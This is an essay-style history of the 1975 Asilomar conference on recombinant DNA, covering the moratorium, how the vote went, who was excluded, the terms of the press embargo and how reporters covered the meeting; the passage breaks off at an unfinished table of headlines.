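# Journalists at the 1975 Asilomar conference and the public legitimacy of scientific self-rule

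## What did scientists decide at Asilomar in 1975, and on whose authority?

The International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules took place from February 24 to 27, 1975, at the Asilomar conference center in Pacific Grove, California. About 150 people attended, nearly all of them molecular biologists. Journalists watched, having agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. The biologists had to decide whether to resume a set of experiments that leading researchers had asked their colleagues in July 1974 to stop. They voted to resume most of the work, with safeguards. The next day, a committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funded most research of this kind, turned their statement into interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

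Scientists have cited the meeting as a model ever since. Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who chaired it, took the repeated calls for a new Asilomar as a sign of its success, and in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) credited the conference with letting a contentious technology flourish. Scholars who study science and society, however, have long criticized the meeting as insular, as Botelho (2019) points out in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era*.

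### Recombinant DNA and its feared hazards

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. The technique depends on restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular points. In 1972 researchers in California found that one of these enzymes, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends, so that any two pieces of DNA it has cut will join, whatever organisms they came from. An experimenter could now attach a foreign gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and often pass to one another. Inside a bacterium, the plasmid and the foreign gene would multiply along with their host. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used the method to join two plasmids, each with a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic, and put the result into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. With John Morrow of Stanford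 and other colleagues, they soon put toad DNA into *E. coli* as well.

The choice of bacterium alarmed people because *E. coli* lives in the human intestine and can exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Baltimore (2022), in *Session I Keynote Baltimore*, recalled that in 1973 biologists began to imagine dangerous plasmids that spread by themselves and carry genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or cancer. A researcher might swallow a little of a culture, the bacterium might survive in the gut or pass its new gene to another bacterium that could, and the infection might then spread beyond the laboratory.

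Every link in that chain was uncertain. Most laboratories used a strain called K-12, which researchers generally believed could no longer live outside the laboratory, according to *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010). But many of the new experimenters had trained in biochemistry and knew little about handling germs. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), by a former NIH director, describes researchers sucking virus cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug as a barrier.

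Berg later reported that hundreds of millions of experiments had been done with no documented harm to public health. Nobody at Asilomar had that information, so the decision has to be judged on what people knew at the time.

### The letter of 1973 and the moratorium

The first objection came privately in June 1971, when Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York telephoned Berg about his plan to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), Berg at first dismissed the worry, then talked to friends and colleagues and abandoned the experiment a few months later.

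Two years later, scientists raised the concern as a group. In June 1973, Boyer described what EcoRI could do at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual gathering in New Hampshire. Two listeners asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, for a discussion of the hazards. The chairs found about half an hour on the last morning, and the participants who had not yet left voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government on science. In an archived version of the letter, Singer and Soll (1973) called some of the new hybrid molecules "potentially hazardous to both laboratory workers and the public" and suggested that a study committee recommend guidelines if it saw the need. The participants also agreed to publish their request, and *Science* printed it that September.

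The academy asked Singer who might lead such a committee, and she suggested Berg. He picked six colleagues, and the group met for one day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. Their report, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), appeared in July with eleven signatures, including Cohen's and Boyer's. The signers asked scientists throughout the world to observe a voluntary moratorium on two types of experiment. The first was making plasmids that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The signers also urged caution in joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, asked the NIH director to consider an advisory committee, and proposed an international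 meeting of "involved scientists" early in 1975. They conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk."

There was no penalty for breaking the moratorium, but by Berg's account everyone observed it. Philip Handler, the academy's president, did not want the report to look like a private letter from some scientists to their colleagues, so in late May, more than a month after the meeting at MIT, the self-selected group agreed to become a formal committee of the academy. By then it had already reached its main conclusion without a mandate. Fredrickson thinks the official status helped protect the signers from the charge that a handful of Americans had impulsively stopped a whole field, and it probably did.

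### The decision of February 27

David Baltimore of MIT opened the conference by telling the participants that if they could not reach a consensus, there was nobody else to turn to. They spent most of the next three days on technical talks and draft rules from three working groups. The group on plasmids proposed an elaborate scheme of restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience of organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little. James Watson, who had signed the call for the moratorium, now wanted it lifted without adopting the plasmid group's categories. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, argued more constructively for breeding plasmids and bacteria so feeble that they would die if they escaped.

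On Wednesday night the organizers wrote a provisional statement in six sections. Every participant had a copy when the final session opened at 8:30 on Thursday morning, and Berg had until noon to get it approved. When somebody asked whether they would vote on each paragraph, he said he preferred something more informal. Brenner pressed for a vote on one sentence, which said that work should go on with appropriate safeguards and that the pause was over. An overwhelming majority raised their hands in favor. During the rest of the morning, participants quarreled over what level of precaution each experiment required, and one man protested that his working group's careful text had "been prostituted."

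As the lunch bell rang, Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole document as a provisional statement. Cohen objected loudly that he could not support something without seeing its wording. Berg called for those opposed, and four or five hands went up. Fredrickson identifies three of the dissenters as Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky later said they had also voted no. The size of the majority is a poor guide to how convinced people were. Anderson, who still thought the meeting lacked people with the right experience, voted yes because he had not had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative.

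What they had agreed on was a principle of matching. The greater the estimated risk of an experiment, the stronger its containment should be, containment being the laboratory barriers and weakened organisms that keep engineered microbes from escaping. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), which the five organizers published that June, has four levels:

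| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating, drinking or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Also no pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes sprays |
| Moderate | Also gloves, air pressure that keeps air flowing inward, and organisms that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Also air locks, showers on exit, treatment of air and waste, and rigorously tested weakened organisms |

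Work with bacteria that swap genes in nature could go ahead at the minimal level. Cloning random pieces of DNA from mammals and birds required the moderate level. The organizers listed a few experiments that nobody should do yet, including cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes, and growing more than ten liters of bacteria able to make a harmful product. They expected to move experiments to looser or stricter levels as evidence came in.

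The published statement differed slightly from the one participants voted on. According to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, the meeting left the organizers to redraft the statement in light of the balloting and letters that arrived afterwards. They dropped a section meant mainly for American institutions because the participants had never discussed it. The NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules at its first meeting, on February 28, two months before the organizers sent their revised version to the academy.

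The authority for the decision had several parts, none of which was a public mandate. The show of hands was not binding. The academy lent its name, and the NIH could enforce the rules by withholding money from laboratories that ignored them.

### Who was in the room, and who was missing

Berg asked for suggestions but made the final list of invitations himself. Berg and colleagues describe three kinds of invitee: people the session chairs had chosen, people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA research, and experts with special knowledge of the hazards. They said they limited attendance to get the frankest possible discussion of the risks. Excluding the press, they counted 83 participants from American research, government and industrial institutions and 51 from abroad. They did not seek official representatives of any agency.

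Critics have named many absentees. Kourilsky, who came from the Pasteur Institute in Paris, noted the absence of ecologists. Cobb singles out Matthew Meselson of Harvard, a campaigner against biological weapons who could have explained how an enemy might use the new technique. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, suggested that the organizers might have sought nominations from health organizations in fields such as infectious disease, and brought in environmental and workplace safety groups. He admitted that with a wider circle the organizers might have lost control of the issues. That would be a real drawback for anyone who wanted rules within four days, but it is also close to what the critics were asking for.

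The choice of participants shaped the agenda. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the dispute's legacy around Boston, describes a meeting to discuss the conditions under which the research should proceed, but not whether it should proceed at all. Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, argues that Asilomar narrowed a public debate about biology and the human future that had been running since the 1960s. Berg has replied to such complaints that gene therapy and modified crops were still far off, whereas people were already planning the risky experiments. This is a fair defense of a short agenda, but it doesn't explain why the people planning the experiments should be the ones to write it.

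On Wednesday morning of the meeting, participants received copies of an open letter from Science for the People, an organization of politically radical scientists. The letter's nine signers were bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists at Harvard, MIT and Boston University. In *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA*, Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues did not believe their profession "capable of wisely regulating this development alone." They insisted that the public take part in the decision and wanted the moratorium to continue until it could. The conference never formally discussed the letter, and scientific talks filled the rest of the morning. Berg, one of the organizers, had invited one of the signers, Jonathan Beckwith, but he did not come. Science for the People was still objecting a year later, in its magazine article *Gene Implantation*, that almost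 all of the people in charge had been directors of research.

### Self-rule, legitimacy and trust

Asilomar was an exercise in scientific self-rule, in which researchers set and apply the limits on their own work and outsiders have no vote. Whether the public accepts such an arrangement depends on whether people accept that the body has the right to decide (legitimacy) and whether they expect it to decide well (trust).

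The lawyers whom the organizers had invited treated trust in the scientists' judgment and the legitimacy of their self-rule as separate questions. Harold Green, a Washington lawyer, highly praised the biologists for their moratorium but told them in the same talk that the government would ultimately determine policy. He then called government the most imperfect of society's imperfect institutions. He evidently thought well of the scientists' judgment, yet gave the last word to a body whose judgment he rated low. Daniel Singer, who led a panel of lawyers on the third evening, also complimented the scientists on their sense of responsibility, but reminded them that the public was paying for the research and would have to have its say. The signers of the open letter both doubted that biologists would regulate wisely and denied that they should regulate alone.

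According to Fredrickson, the lawyers' warnings made the scientists more determined to unite and show that they could finish what they had begun. Berg later acknowledged the motive, writing that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology" (quoted in *Trust in Science*, a 2017 analysis of a more recent call for a research ban). He claims that "we gained the public's trust" because the people with most to lose had raised the alarm themselves. That is a good reason to believe they were sincere, but it gives a laboratory cleaner or a neighbor no reason to think the choice was the scientists' to make. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up the question for itself.

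The case for scientific self-rule was strongest at the start, when hardly anyone outside the field knew there was a hazard to discuss. It weakened once the participants moved from describing risks to deciding which risks other people should bear. Neither the reporters in the chapel at Asilomar nor their readers had a vote on that. Reporters could tell the public how the biologists had argued, who had dissented and what had stayed off the agenda, and readers could use these facts to judge whether the scientists deserved trust. It is much less clear how the facts could give anyone a share in the decision, since the first stories would appear only after the vote.

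## How did reporters get into the meeting, and what did they agree to?

Paul Berg organized a first conference at Asilomar in January 1973, and nobody tried to bring the press to it. The National Academy of Sciences later held a press conference to announce the moratorium and a plan for a larger meeting. Sixteen reporters attended that meeting, held at Asilomar in February 1975. They got in by agreeing to an embargo, which barred them from publishing anything until the conference ended.

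### The closed meeting of January 1973

About 100 biomedical scientists, nearly all of them American, spent three days at Asilomar in January 1973 discussing the hazards of research on tumor viruses. Fredrickson says there was no effort to invite the press. But the organizers published the proceedings as a book, and some of it is frank. Francis Black of Yale argued that if five or ten people lost their lives in the search for the causes of cancer, this might be "a small price" for the lives it could save. James Watson replied that he could not accept the deaths so easily, because the victims might have no connection with the experiments.

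The scientists' disagreement would have made a newspaper story, but it appeared instead in a technical volume from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Berg (2000) remarked in his oral history, *A Stanford Professor's Career in Biochemistry, Science Politics, and the Biotechnology Industry*, that most people did not know the 1973 meeting had taken place and that few knew of its proceedings.

The proceedings did not mention recombinant DNA, and news of that work also spread slowly. According to Time's *Doomsday*, little of it had reached anyone but molecular biologists until the summer of 1973, and the few reports were in scientific journals that lay readers could barely understand. The letter that Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll sent to the academy that summer also appeared in a journal, *Science*, but this one employed reporters as well as publishing research. One of them, Nicholas Wade, who would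 be among the sixteen reporters at Asilomar, wrote an article that November on the new uncertainties facing microbiologists.

### The press conference of July 18, 1974

Robert Pollack warned Berg about his tumor virus experiment in 1971. That summer, he reportedly complained that nobody should do the riskiest experiments in secret and then present the rest of the field with a *fait accompli* at a press conference. On July 18, 1974, the academy held a press conference to release a report in which its committee, made up of Berg and ten colleagues, asked for the moratorium.

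*Science* published the report in its July 26 issue, so reporters could have the text eight days before the issue date. The news reached Britain within those eight days. Kenneth Murray, a molecular biologist in Edinburgh, wrote a note about the report for the July 26 issue of *Nature* and ended it with a line from a comment that the *Manchester Guardian* had already published.

Many scientists disliked the moratorium, and Berg recalled that they also complained about how it was announced. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, wrote to *Nature* that he wished the academy had presented its statement "less pompously." He had a particular reason to be annoyed, because the version in *Nature* omitted a word and so seemed to ban research he had been doing for years.

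The announcement let Berg and his colleagues speak first, which was its great advantage for them. Berg argued in his oral history that if they had not raised the safety question, Science for the People would have raised it in more frightening terms, and that speaking first blunted the group's message. In 2004 he similarly wrote that word of the risk had come from the researchers and not "from some investigative reporter or disaffected scientist." Both accounts are retrospective, so they are weak evidence of what anyone intended in July 1974, but they accurately describe what the press conference achieved. The public heard about the hazard and the scientists' remedy on the same day, from the same people.

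The announcement also made it harder to keep reporters away from the next meeting. The report had called for an international conference early in 1975, which gave any interested newspaper about seven months' notice. If the organizers had barred reporters, the ban would probably have become a story.

### Sixteen invitations

The organizing committee met at MIT on September 10, 1974, and nearly completed the program that day. It also decided to keep audiotapes as an archive instead of publishing proceedings, which would take too much time and staff. This reversed the arrangement of 1973, when there had been a book and no reporters. In 1975 the organizers would publish a short statement of the meeting's conclusions, and anyone who wanted to know how individual scientists had argued would depend on the press.

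Berg made the final decisions on invitations, but Fredrickson does not say whether Berg also chose the journalists, who first wanted them there, whether anyone objected, or why there were sixteen. He refers readers to four pages on the press arrangements in John Lear's 1978 book, *Recombinant DNA: The Untold Story*. Lear, a former science editor of the magazine *Saturday Review*, is not on the list of reporters who attended, and he was a committed critic of the scientists. The *Kirkus Reviews* reviewer (1978) wished he had been less polemical and noted that he accused all but a few of them of arrogance. Chira (1978), in *Behind the Genetics Controversy*, a review for the *Harvard Crimson*, found the book passionate and convincing. Lear's account of the organizers' motives is worth comparing with their own letters and minutes.

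*Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (Leber, 2025), a German study of how historians recorded the controversy, says the organizers hoped to confine the question of risk to a debate among scientists. David Baltimore told the participants on the first morning that they had been invited for their expertise or their involvement in the science. But the meeting was publicly funded. Its official program, the National Academy of Sciences' *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), names the academy as sponsor and two federal bodies, the National Cancer Institute and the National Science Foundation, as funders. An embargo let the press watch the meeting while keeping the argument among the participants until they had finished it.

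### The rules

All sixteen reporters accepted the main condition, which was to file no copy until the conference ended. This was stricter than a promise not to publish, because they could not even send their editors drafts to hold until then.

The rules on recording came later, on the first morning. The participants had learned that the organizers were taping the sessions for the archive and that any speaker could ask for the machine to be turned off, but nobody did. Then they noticed what Fredrickson calls a "small forest of microphones," which belonged to the press. The invitations had evidently not settled whether reporters could record, because a discussion followed. It ended in a compromise: reporters could use their recorders to prepare their stories but could not broadcast any part of the tapes.

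These terms suited newspaper reporters, because tapes let them quote technical sentences correctly, which helped speakers as much as readers. The terms were less favorable to broadcasters. The embargo would expire in four days, but Fredrickson mentions no end date for the ban on broadcasting. Angela Fritz of the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation could describe a quarrel on the air but could not play a recording of it. The same restriction applied to Graham Chedd, who worked for the television series *Nova* as well as the magazine *New Scientist*.

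The academy's own tapes survived. Fredrickson went back to them around 1990, and his quotations from the lawyer Harold Green come from the recording. In principle, a historian can use the tapes to check what the reporters wrote against what the speakers said, though they were no help to newspaper readers in March 1975.

The conference ended at 12:15 p.m. on Thursday, February 27. Under their promise, reporters could file at once, in time for Friday's newspapers, but Fredrickson describes the press as breaking its silence around the time of a press conference on Friday.

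### What the embargo did for the speakers

Without the embargo, a daily newspaper reporter would have filed stories on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and the participants would have spent each following day answering for what they had said. On Monday morning, Berg remarked that the organizers were neither prepared nor experienced in how to reach a decision. On Tuesday, Joshua Lederberg warned that the plasmid group's proposals might end up "crystallizing into legislation." If Lederberg's warning had appeared in Wednesday's *Washington Post*, members of Congress could have taken an interest before the biologists had agreed on anything.

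The working group on animal viruses is the clearest case. On Tuesday evening, all but one of its members recommended going ahead with experiments under existing federal safety guidelines for tumor viruses, with an exception for highly dangerous ones. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, refused to sign. He wrote his own minority report, which said the experiments should wait until researchers had developed safer vectors, the plasmids or viruses that carry foreign DNA into a cell. A day later the group produced an amended report that endorsed using weakened organisms as well as laboratory barriers. It had eight signatures and no dissent. The majority seems to have moved some way toward Lewis, and it could do so before newspapers reported that the virus experts were split and who was on which side.

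The embargo protected speakers less than a promise of confidentiality would have, because every remark could appear in print with a name attached by the end of the week. A cautious person still had reason to keep quiet, but few people at Asilomar seem to have been cautious. Anderson attacked the plasmid group's grammar as well as its science. Singer jumped up to ask Watson what had changed in six months to make him abandon a moratorium he had helped to start. Both spoke in front of the microphones, which suggests that the reporters' presence did little to inhibit debate, though we can't know what quieter participants would have added in a closed room.

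### What it did for the reporters and their rivals

The embargo gave reporters time to attend the sessions instead of leaving to file stories. Monday afternoon's program alone included talks on how bacteria take up DNA and on the "phenotypic expression of plasmids," meaning the traits that plasmids give to bacteria. More sessions began at 7:30 each evening, which was 10:30 in New York. Without the embargo, a reporter trying to make the next morning's edition of an East Coast newspaper would have had to miss most of them, including the lawyers' panel on Wednesday. Fredrickson jokes that the reporters who stayed throughout had earned honorary degrees in molecular biology.

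Because all the reporters had promised to wait, the embargo also let them take time to understand a dispute without the risk that a competitor would publish first. But it combined several days of news into one story, which would naturally begin with the latest event. On Tuesday night, the news would have been that experts disagreed about tumor viruses. By Thursday afternoon, the news was that the conference had reached a decision, and Tuesday's disagreement had become background.

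Under this agreement, a daily newspaper gave up three days of possible headlines. The weeklies *Science* and *Nature* gave up much less, and *Rolling Stone*, whose long article appeared in June, gave up nothing.

Outlets without an invitation had promised nothing, so one of them could have telephoned a participant on Tuesday and printed whatever he was willing to say. But it would have had a secondhand account of a highly technical argument and no way to check it. Once the embargo lifted, its competitors inside would have four days of notes and tapes. The invitation was therefore worth having even with the condition attached, which gave the organizers considerable power over the terms.

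### What it cost readers

The embargo at Asilomar lasted the whole time the participants were making up their minds. Most embargoes do readers little harm, because if a medical journal gives reporters a paper on Monday and lets them publish on Thursday, the findings are the same on both days. On Wednesday morning at Asilomar, the participants received the open letter from Science for the People, which said the public must take part in the decision. Readers who agreed could not learn about the letter from the reporters present until after the decision had been made.

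The NIH's advisory committee adopted its interim rules on the Friday, so even the earliest morning newspaper reports of the scientists' recommendations appeared on the day those recommendations became federal policy.

In the organizers' defense, the meeting was no secret and the rules were provisional. The academy had announced the plan in July, and anyone with a view on recombinant DNA could have expressed it during the autumn. The NIH did not issue its full guidelines until June 23, 1976, nearly sixteen months after the conference. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who later served on the advisory committee, took part in a public review of the draft, which he describes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, *The Recombinant DNA Controversy* (2001). Readers therefore had a good deal of time to object to the details. But they had lost the chance to object before most of the leading scientists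 in the field backed a common position, when an objection might have had the most effect.

### Who the sixteen were

Fredrickson's list of participants gives the reporters' names and employers:

| Type of outlet | Reporters |
|---|---|
| American daily newspapers | George Alexander (*Los Angeles Times*), Stuart Auerbach (*Washington Post*), Jerry Bishop (*Wall Street Journal*), Robert Cooke (*Boston Globe*), Victor McElheny (*New York Times*), Dave Perlman (*San Francisco Chronicle*), Judy Randal (*Washington Star-News*) |
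| General outlets abroad | Rainer Flohl (*Frankfurter Allgemeine*), Angela Fritz (Canadian Broadcasting Corporation) |
| American general magazine | Michael Rogers (*Rolling Stone*) |
| Science and medical publications | Graham Chedd (*New Scientist* and *Nova*), Gail McBride (*Journal of the American Medical Association*), Colin Norman (*Nature*), Cristine Russell (*BioScience*), Nicholas Wade (*Science*), Janet Weinberg (*Science News*) |

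*Time* counted eighteen reporters, 134 scientists and a handful of lawyers. It gives no names, so the sixteen reporters on Fredrickson's list is the safer figure. *Money and murder* (Leber and Cobb, 2025) also gives sixteen, but it may well rely on the same list.

Ten of the sixteen reporters wrote for general outlets, though the organizers could easily have filled the seats with specialists and still claimed that the press had been there. The *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* reached many of the people who would decide on research budgets and regulations. The *Boston Globe* reached the neighbors of Harvard and MIT, who would argue about recombinant DNA the following year. *Rolling Stone* reached readers who might never have read a science page.

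The other six wrote mainly for people who already followed science or medicine, so more than a third of the seats went to outlets with comparatively few lay readers. Three of their publications, *Science*, *BioScience* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, belonged to associations of scientists or doctors. This did not necessarily make their reporters deferential, and Wade later wrote a book about the controversy.

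The most important absences from the list are the wire services, the Associated Press and United Press International. They sold stories to newspapers all over the country, including many that had no science writer and could not have sent anyone to California for a week. A small newspaper in Michigan or Alabama would have had to take its account from one of the papers that were there, or from the press conference afterwards. The seven American dailies at the meeting were from Boston, New York, Washington, Los Angeles and San Francisco. No newspaper from Ann Arbor, Madison, Birmingham or Seattle sent a reporter, although scientists from universities in those cities attended.

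The foreign press was even more sparsely represented. Scientists from a dozen countries attended, including five from the Soviet Union and about ten from Britain. The only British publications present were *Nature* and *New Scientist*. No British daily newspaper was there, even though the *Guardian* had commented on the moratorium within days. No French, Japanese or Soviet reporters attended.

### Guests or a public?

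These gaps matter more because the reporters were guests, not members of the public at an open meeting. The hosts decided which outlets could come and when they could write, so it is hard to see how the reporters could stand in for the public. A member of the public at a town meeting can object to the agenda, or tell the neighbors what is happening in time for them to come. The reporters at Asilomar had promised not to report on the meeting until it was over, and they had no place on the program. An encyclopedia entry on the *Asilomar Conference* counts 153 participants, all of them scientists except sixteen journalists and four lawyers. The lawyers gave talks, but the journalists had come only to watch.

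Walters calls Asilomar "an important and highly constructive endeavor," but he mentions its "semi-private character" and narrow invitation list as details one might quibble with. The organizers were inconsistent about whether reporters counted as participants. In their 1975 report, they left the press out of the count. In 2004, Berg wrote that more than a tenth of the participants had come from the news media, and he gave this as a reason the public had trusted the result.

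Berg answers the charge of secrecy by saying that the reporters saw everything and were free to criticize it afterwards. He says they chronicled the "bickering, bitter accusations, wavering views" along with the consensus. The evidence supports him. Fredrickson took his descriptions of the conference's angriest scenes from *Biohazard*, the 1977 book by the *Rolling Stone* reporter Michael Rogers. Rogers is his source for Anderson's humiliation of the plasmid group and for Watson's change of heart, and one of his sources for the final vote count. Rogers admired Sydney Brenner, whom he called "the single most forceful presence at Asilomar," but he still recorded how badly others had behaved.

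The reporters were good, independent witnesses, but they could not bring anyone else into the argument while it was going on. The embargo was only part of the reason. The organizers could have lifted it on Wednesday night, when they sat down to write the provisional statement. The first three days would still have been free of headlines, and readers would have known about the dispute before the vote. But readers would have had only a few hours to act, because the printed program gave all of Thursday morning to "discussion and adoption of conference statement," with adjournment at noon. To let the public respond, the organizers would have had to publish a draft and adopt it at a later meeting.

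## What did the reporters tell the public?

Most people outside molecular biology learned about Asilomar from the press. The first news stories, with headlines about rules and safeguards, appeared three months before the organizers' own summary came out in June 1975. Fredrickson recounts that Philip Handler, the academy's president, said the organizers had written the summary "only to the cognoscenti in the field." Michael Rogers's long account of the quarrels also appeared that June, in *Rolling Stone*, and by 1977 *Time* was covering the subject under the headline "Doomsday: Tinkering with Life."

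### The first headlines

A *New York Times* report, quoted in InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*, said the purpose of the conference was "to balance the potential hazards and benefits of the new techniques for manipulating genes." This fairly describes what most of the participants thought they were doing. But the phrase does not indicate that anyone disputed the scientists' right to do the balancing, as the nine signers of an open letter from Science for the People had done on the third day.

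The specialist weeklies came out the following week. Colin Norman's report in *Nature*, on March 6, had the headline "Berg conference favors use of weak strains." The conference had backed Sydney Brenner's idea of breeding bacteria too weak to survive if they escaped. This was useful news for readers who worked in laboratories, because they would soon have to use such strains. The headline also named the conference after Berg, who had chaired it and drawn up the invitations. Science News' *Asilomar Decision* (1975) appeared two days later, with the subtitle "Unprecedented Guidelines for Gene-Transplant Research."

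The *Times* phrase is about risk, *Nature*'s headline is about a technical remedy, and *Science News*'s is about regulation. In all three, scientists have a problem under control. None mentions disagreement, although reporters had watched four or five people vote against the final statement and a virologist hold out alone against his working group. A headline saying that scientists were returning to experiments they had thought too dangerous in July would have been just as accurate but would have made a very different impression.

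Editors usually write headlines, so headlines are better evidence of framing (what a publication chose to present as the issue) than of what the reporters thought. Victor McElheny, who covered the meeting for the *New York Times*, thought the scientists had attempted something almost impossible, as he recalled in a later interview in *Attempting the impossible at Asilomar*. They had mixed technical questions with political and social ones, he said, and like any other group they were "inadequately equipped to do all these things in the same timeframe." He had not expected politicians to come down on them "like a ton of bricks." He was speaking with hindsight, but he doesn't seem to have been exaggerating his foresight, since he admitted that he missed the political reaction.

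That skepticism is hard to find in the headlines on his articles. In May 1974, two months before the moratorium, the *Times* ran his "Gene Transplants Seen Helping Farmers and Doctors," which is on the reading list for the Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a podcast on Asilomar. The *Times* ran his "Work on genetic manipulation must continue, scientists insist" in July 1975 and "Genetic engineering, an advancing science" that December. Daily news reporters generally had to attribute opinions to others, and the people McElheny could most easily quote were scientists who wanted to continue the work.

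### Respectful commentary or scare headlines?

Fredrickson says that the reporters, once free to publish, produced "generally laudatory, respectful commentary," but he cites no story in support. Time gave a nearly opposite account. It said newspapers had paid little attention to recombinant DNA until the conference, then "erupted with scare headlines" and exaggerated prophecies of doom. The magazine concluded that the scientists had left Asilomar thinking they had calmed the public when they had increased its fears. The passage does not name any of the newspapers.

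Neither Fredrickson nor Time's writers were neutral. Fredrickson, a former NIH director, wanted to explain why relations between scientists and the public had soured after a promising start. Time's writers had a dramatic story to tell and were writing in 1977, after two years of public argument.

The headlines from the first ten days support Fredrickson's account. "Unprecedented guidelines" is a compliment, and the phrase from the *New York Times* is even-handed. The more frightening headlines in national magazines date from the autumn of 1975 or later, so Time may have dated them too early. But both accounts could be true, because Fredrickson was describing the reporters who sat through the meeting, while Time was describing newspapers in general. An editor in a town without a science writer, working from a short summary, could well have put "killer germs" over a story that a reporter at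 Asilomar would have told calmly. Settling the matter would take a content analysis, which codes a sample of stories by fixed rules and counts what they contain. The sample would have to include small newspapers.

Habitual deference to scientists does not fully explain the respectful tone. In 1969, Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard, who later signed the open letter, and his colleagues isolated a single gene from *E. coli*. He and James Shapiro, a researcher in his laboratory, then called a press conference to denounce their own achievement, saying that "the bad far outweighs the good." According to the Science History Institute podcast, a *New York Times* article a couple of weeks later belittled their arguments by comparing the two men with the first people to make fire, who must soon have realized "what a dangerous weapon they had forged." The podcast's presenter thinks the article made them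 look overwrought and even immature.

Beckwith and Shapiro worried mainly about what governments and others might do with genetics, such as eugenics or biological weapons. Berg and his colleagues warned of laboratory accidents and came with a list of precautions. Reporters could much more easily present this second warning as responsible behavior, because it involved a defined hazard and a decision on a known date, and eminent people were willing to explain both.

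### Michael Rogers's "Pandora's Box Congress"

Rogers (1975) reported on the conference for *Rolling Stone* in *The Pandora's Box Congress*, published on June 19, sixteen weeks after the vote. The title compared the conference to a legislature and suggested that it might be releasing something it could not put back. *Rolling Stone* was a music and culture magazine whose readers had no particular reason to care about plasmids, so Rogers had to make them care about the people involved.

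He also had to learn the science. *Gene Envy* (1977), a student review in The Harvard Crimson, describes him struggling through genetics textbooks "while other journalists read UPI releases," and staying awake in all-night meetings while government health officials snored. This is unfair to the other fifteen reporters, who sat through the same talks on phage and plasmids, but it captures fairly well how he differed from a newspaper reporter with a few hours to write. The review describes his book, *Biohazard*, as a collection of his *Rolling Stone* articles on the developing story.

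Rogers's scenes show how the participants influenced one another, which a report of the final vote could not. In Rogers's telling, which Fredrickson follows, Brenner stood up on Tuesday morning after Joshua Lederberg, Ephraim Anderson and James Watson had all attacked the plasmid group's proposals. He asked whether anyone believed the work could be done "with absolutely no hazard," then paused for effect. None of the critics could easily say yes, so the argument moved from whether to have precautions to which ones to have.

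Brenner then said that they had not come to settle what American laboratories should do "next week." He added that the meeting would have failed if people thought they had. Brenner worked in England and had good reason to want more than a set of American regulations. But by that Friday the NIH had turned the conference's statement into American rules. Someone who read only about the outcome would not have known that the most persuasive speaker in the room had denied that this was the meeting's purpose.

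Rogers's account is colorful, and he clearly enjoyed the clash of personalities. This could make Asilomar seem like a contest between Brenner's good sense and Watson's impatience, with the public's exclusion as a side issue. Watson still kept the article, and the clipping is now among his personal papers at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, in a correspondence folder labeled with Rogers's name and the dates 1975–1976.

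The lawyers' panel on Wednesday evening gave reporters a different kind of drama. Alexander Capron, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, teased the scientists for filling the program with technical talks, which he called "counter-phobic behavior." He told them to accept that some regulation was necessary, that it might restrict their work, and that public bodies would insist on a say in it. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University then explained negligence, strict liability and compensation for injured workers. He suggested almost in passing that the US secretary of labor might have final authority over the rules for their research. According to Fredrickson, the scientists kept returning to this alarming idea until late in the evening.

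Time's retelling dramatized the danger of lawsuits. It said the lawyers "shattered" the calm of the pines and redwoods by pointing out that a technician might sue the head of a laboratory, or that an escaped microbe might infect people outside. These warnings made a better scene than Capron's list, but emphasizing them turned a dispute about who should govern research into one about what an accident might cost the researchers. Dworkin returned to the question of who should govern research three years later in a law article, *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978), whose title joins the two things Asilomar had tried to be, a meeting of experts and a town meeting.

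### How the national coverage changed

The US Senate's health subcommittee, under Edward Kennedy, held a hearing on genetic engineering on April 22, 1975, less than two months after the conference. The official title described its subject as "the relationship of a free society and its scientific community." The senators had thus put the question of authority on the record before Rogers's article came out. In the press, however, danger and promise made the more popular headlines:

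| Date | Publication | Headline |
|---|---|---|
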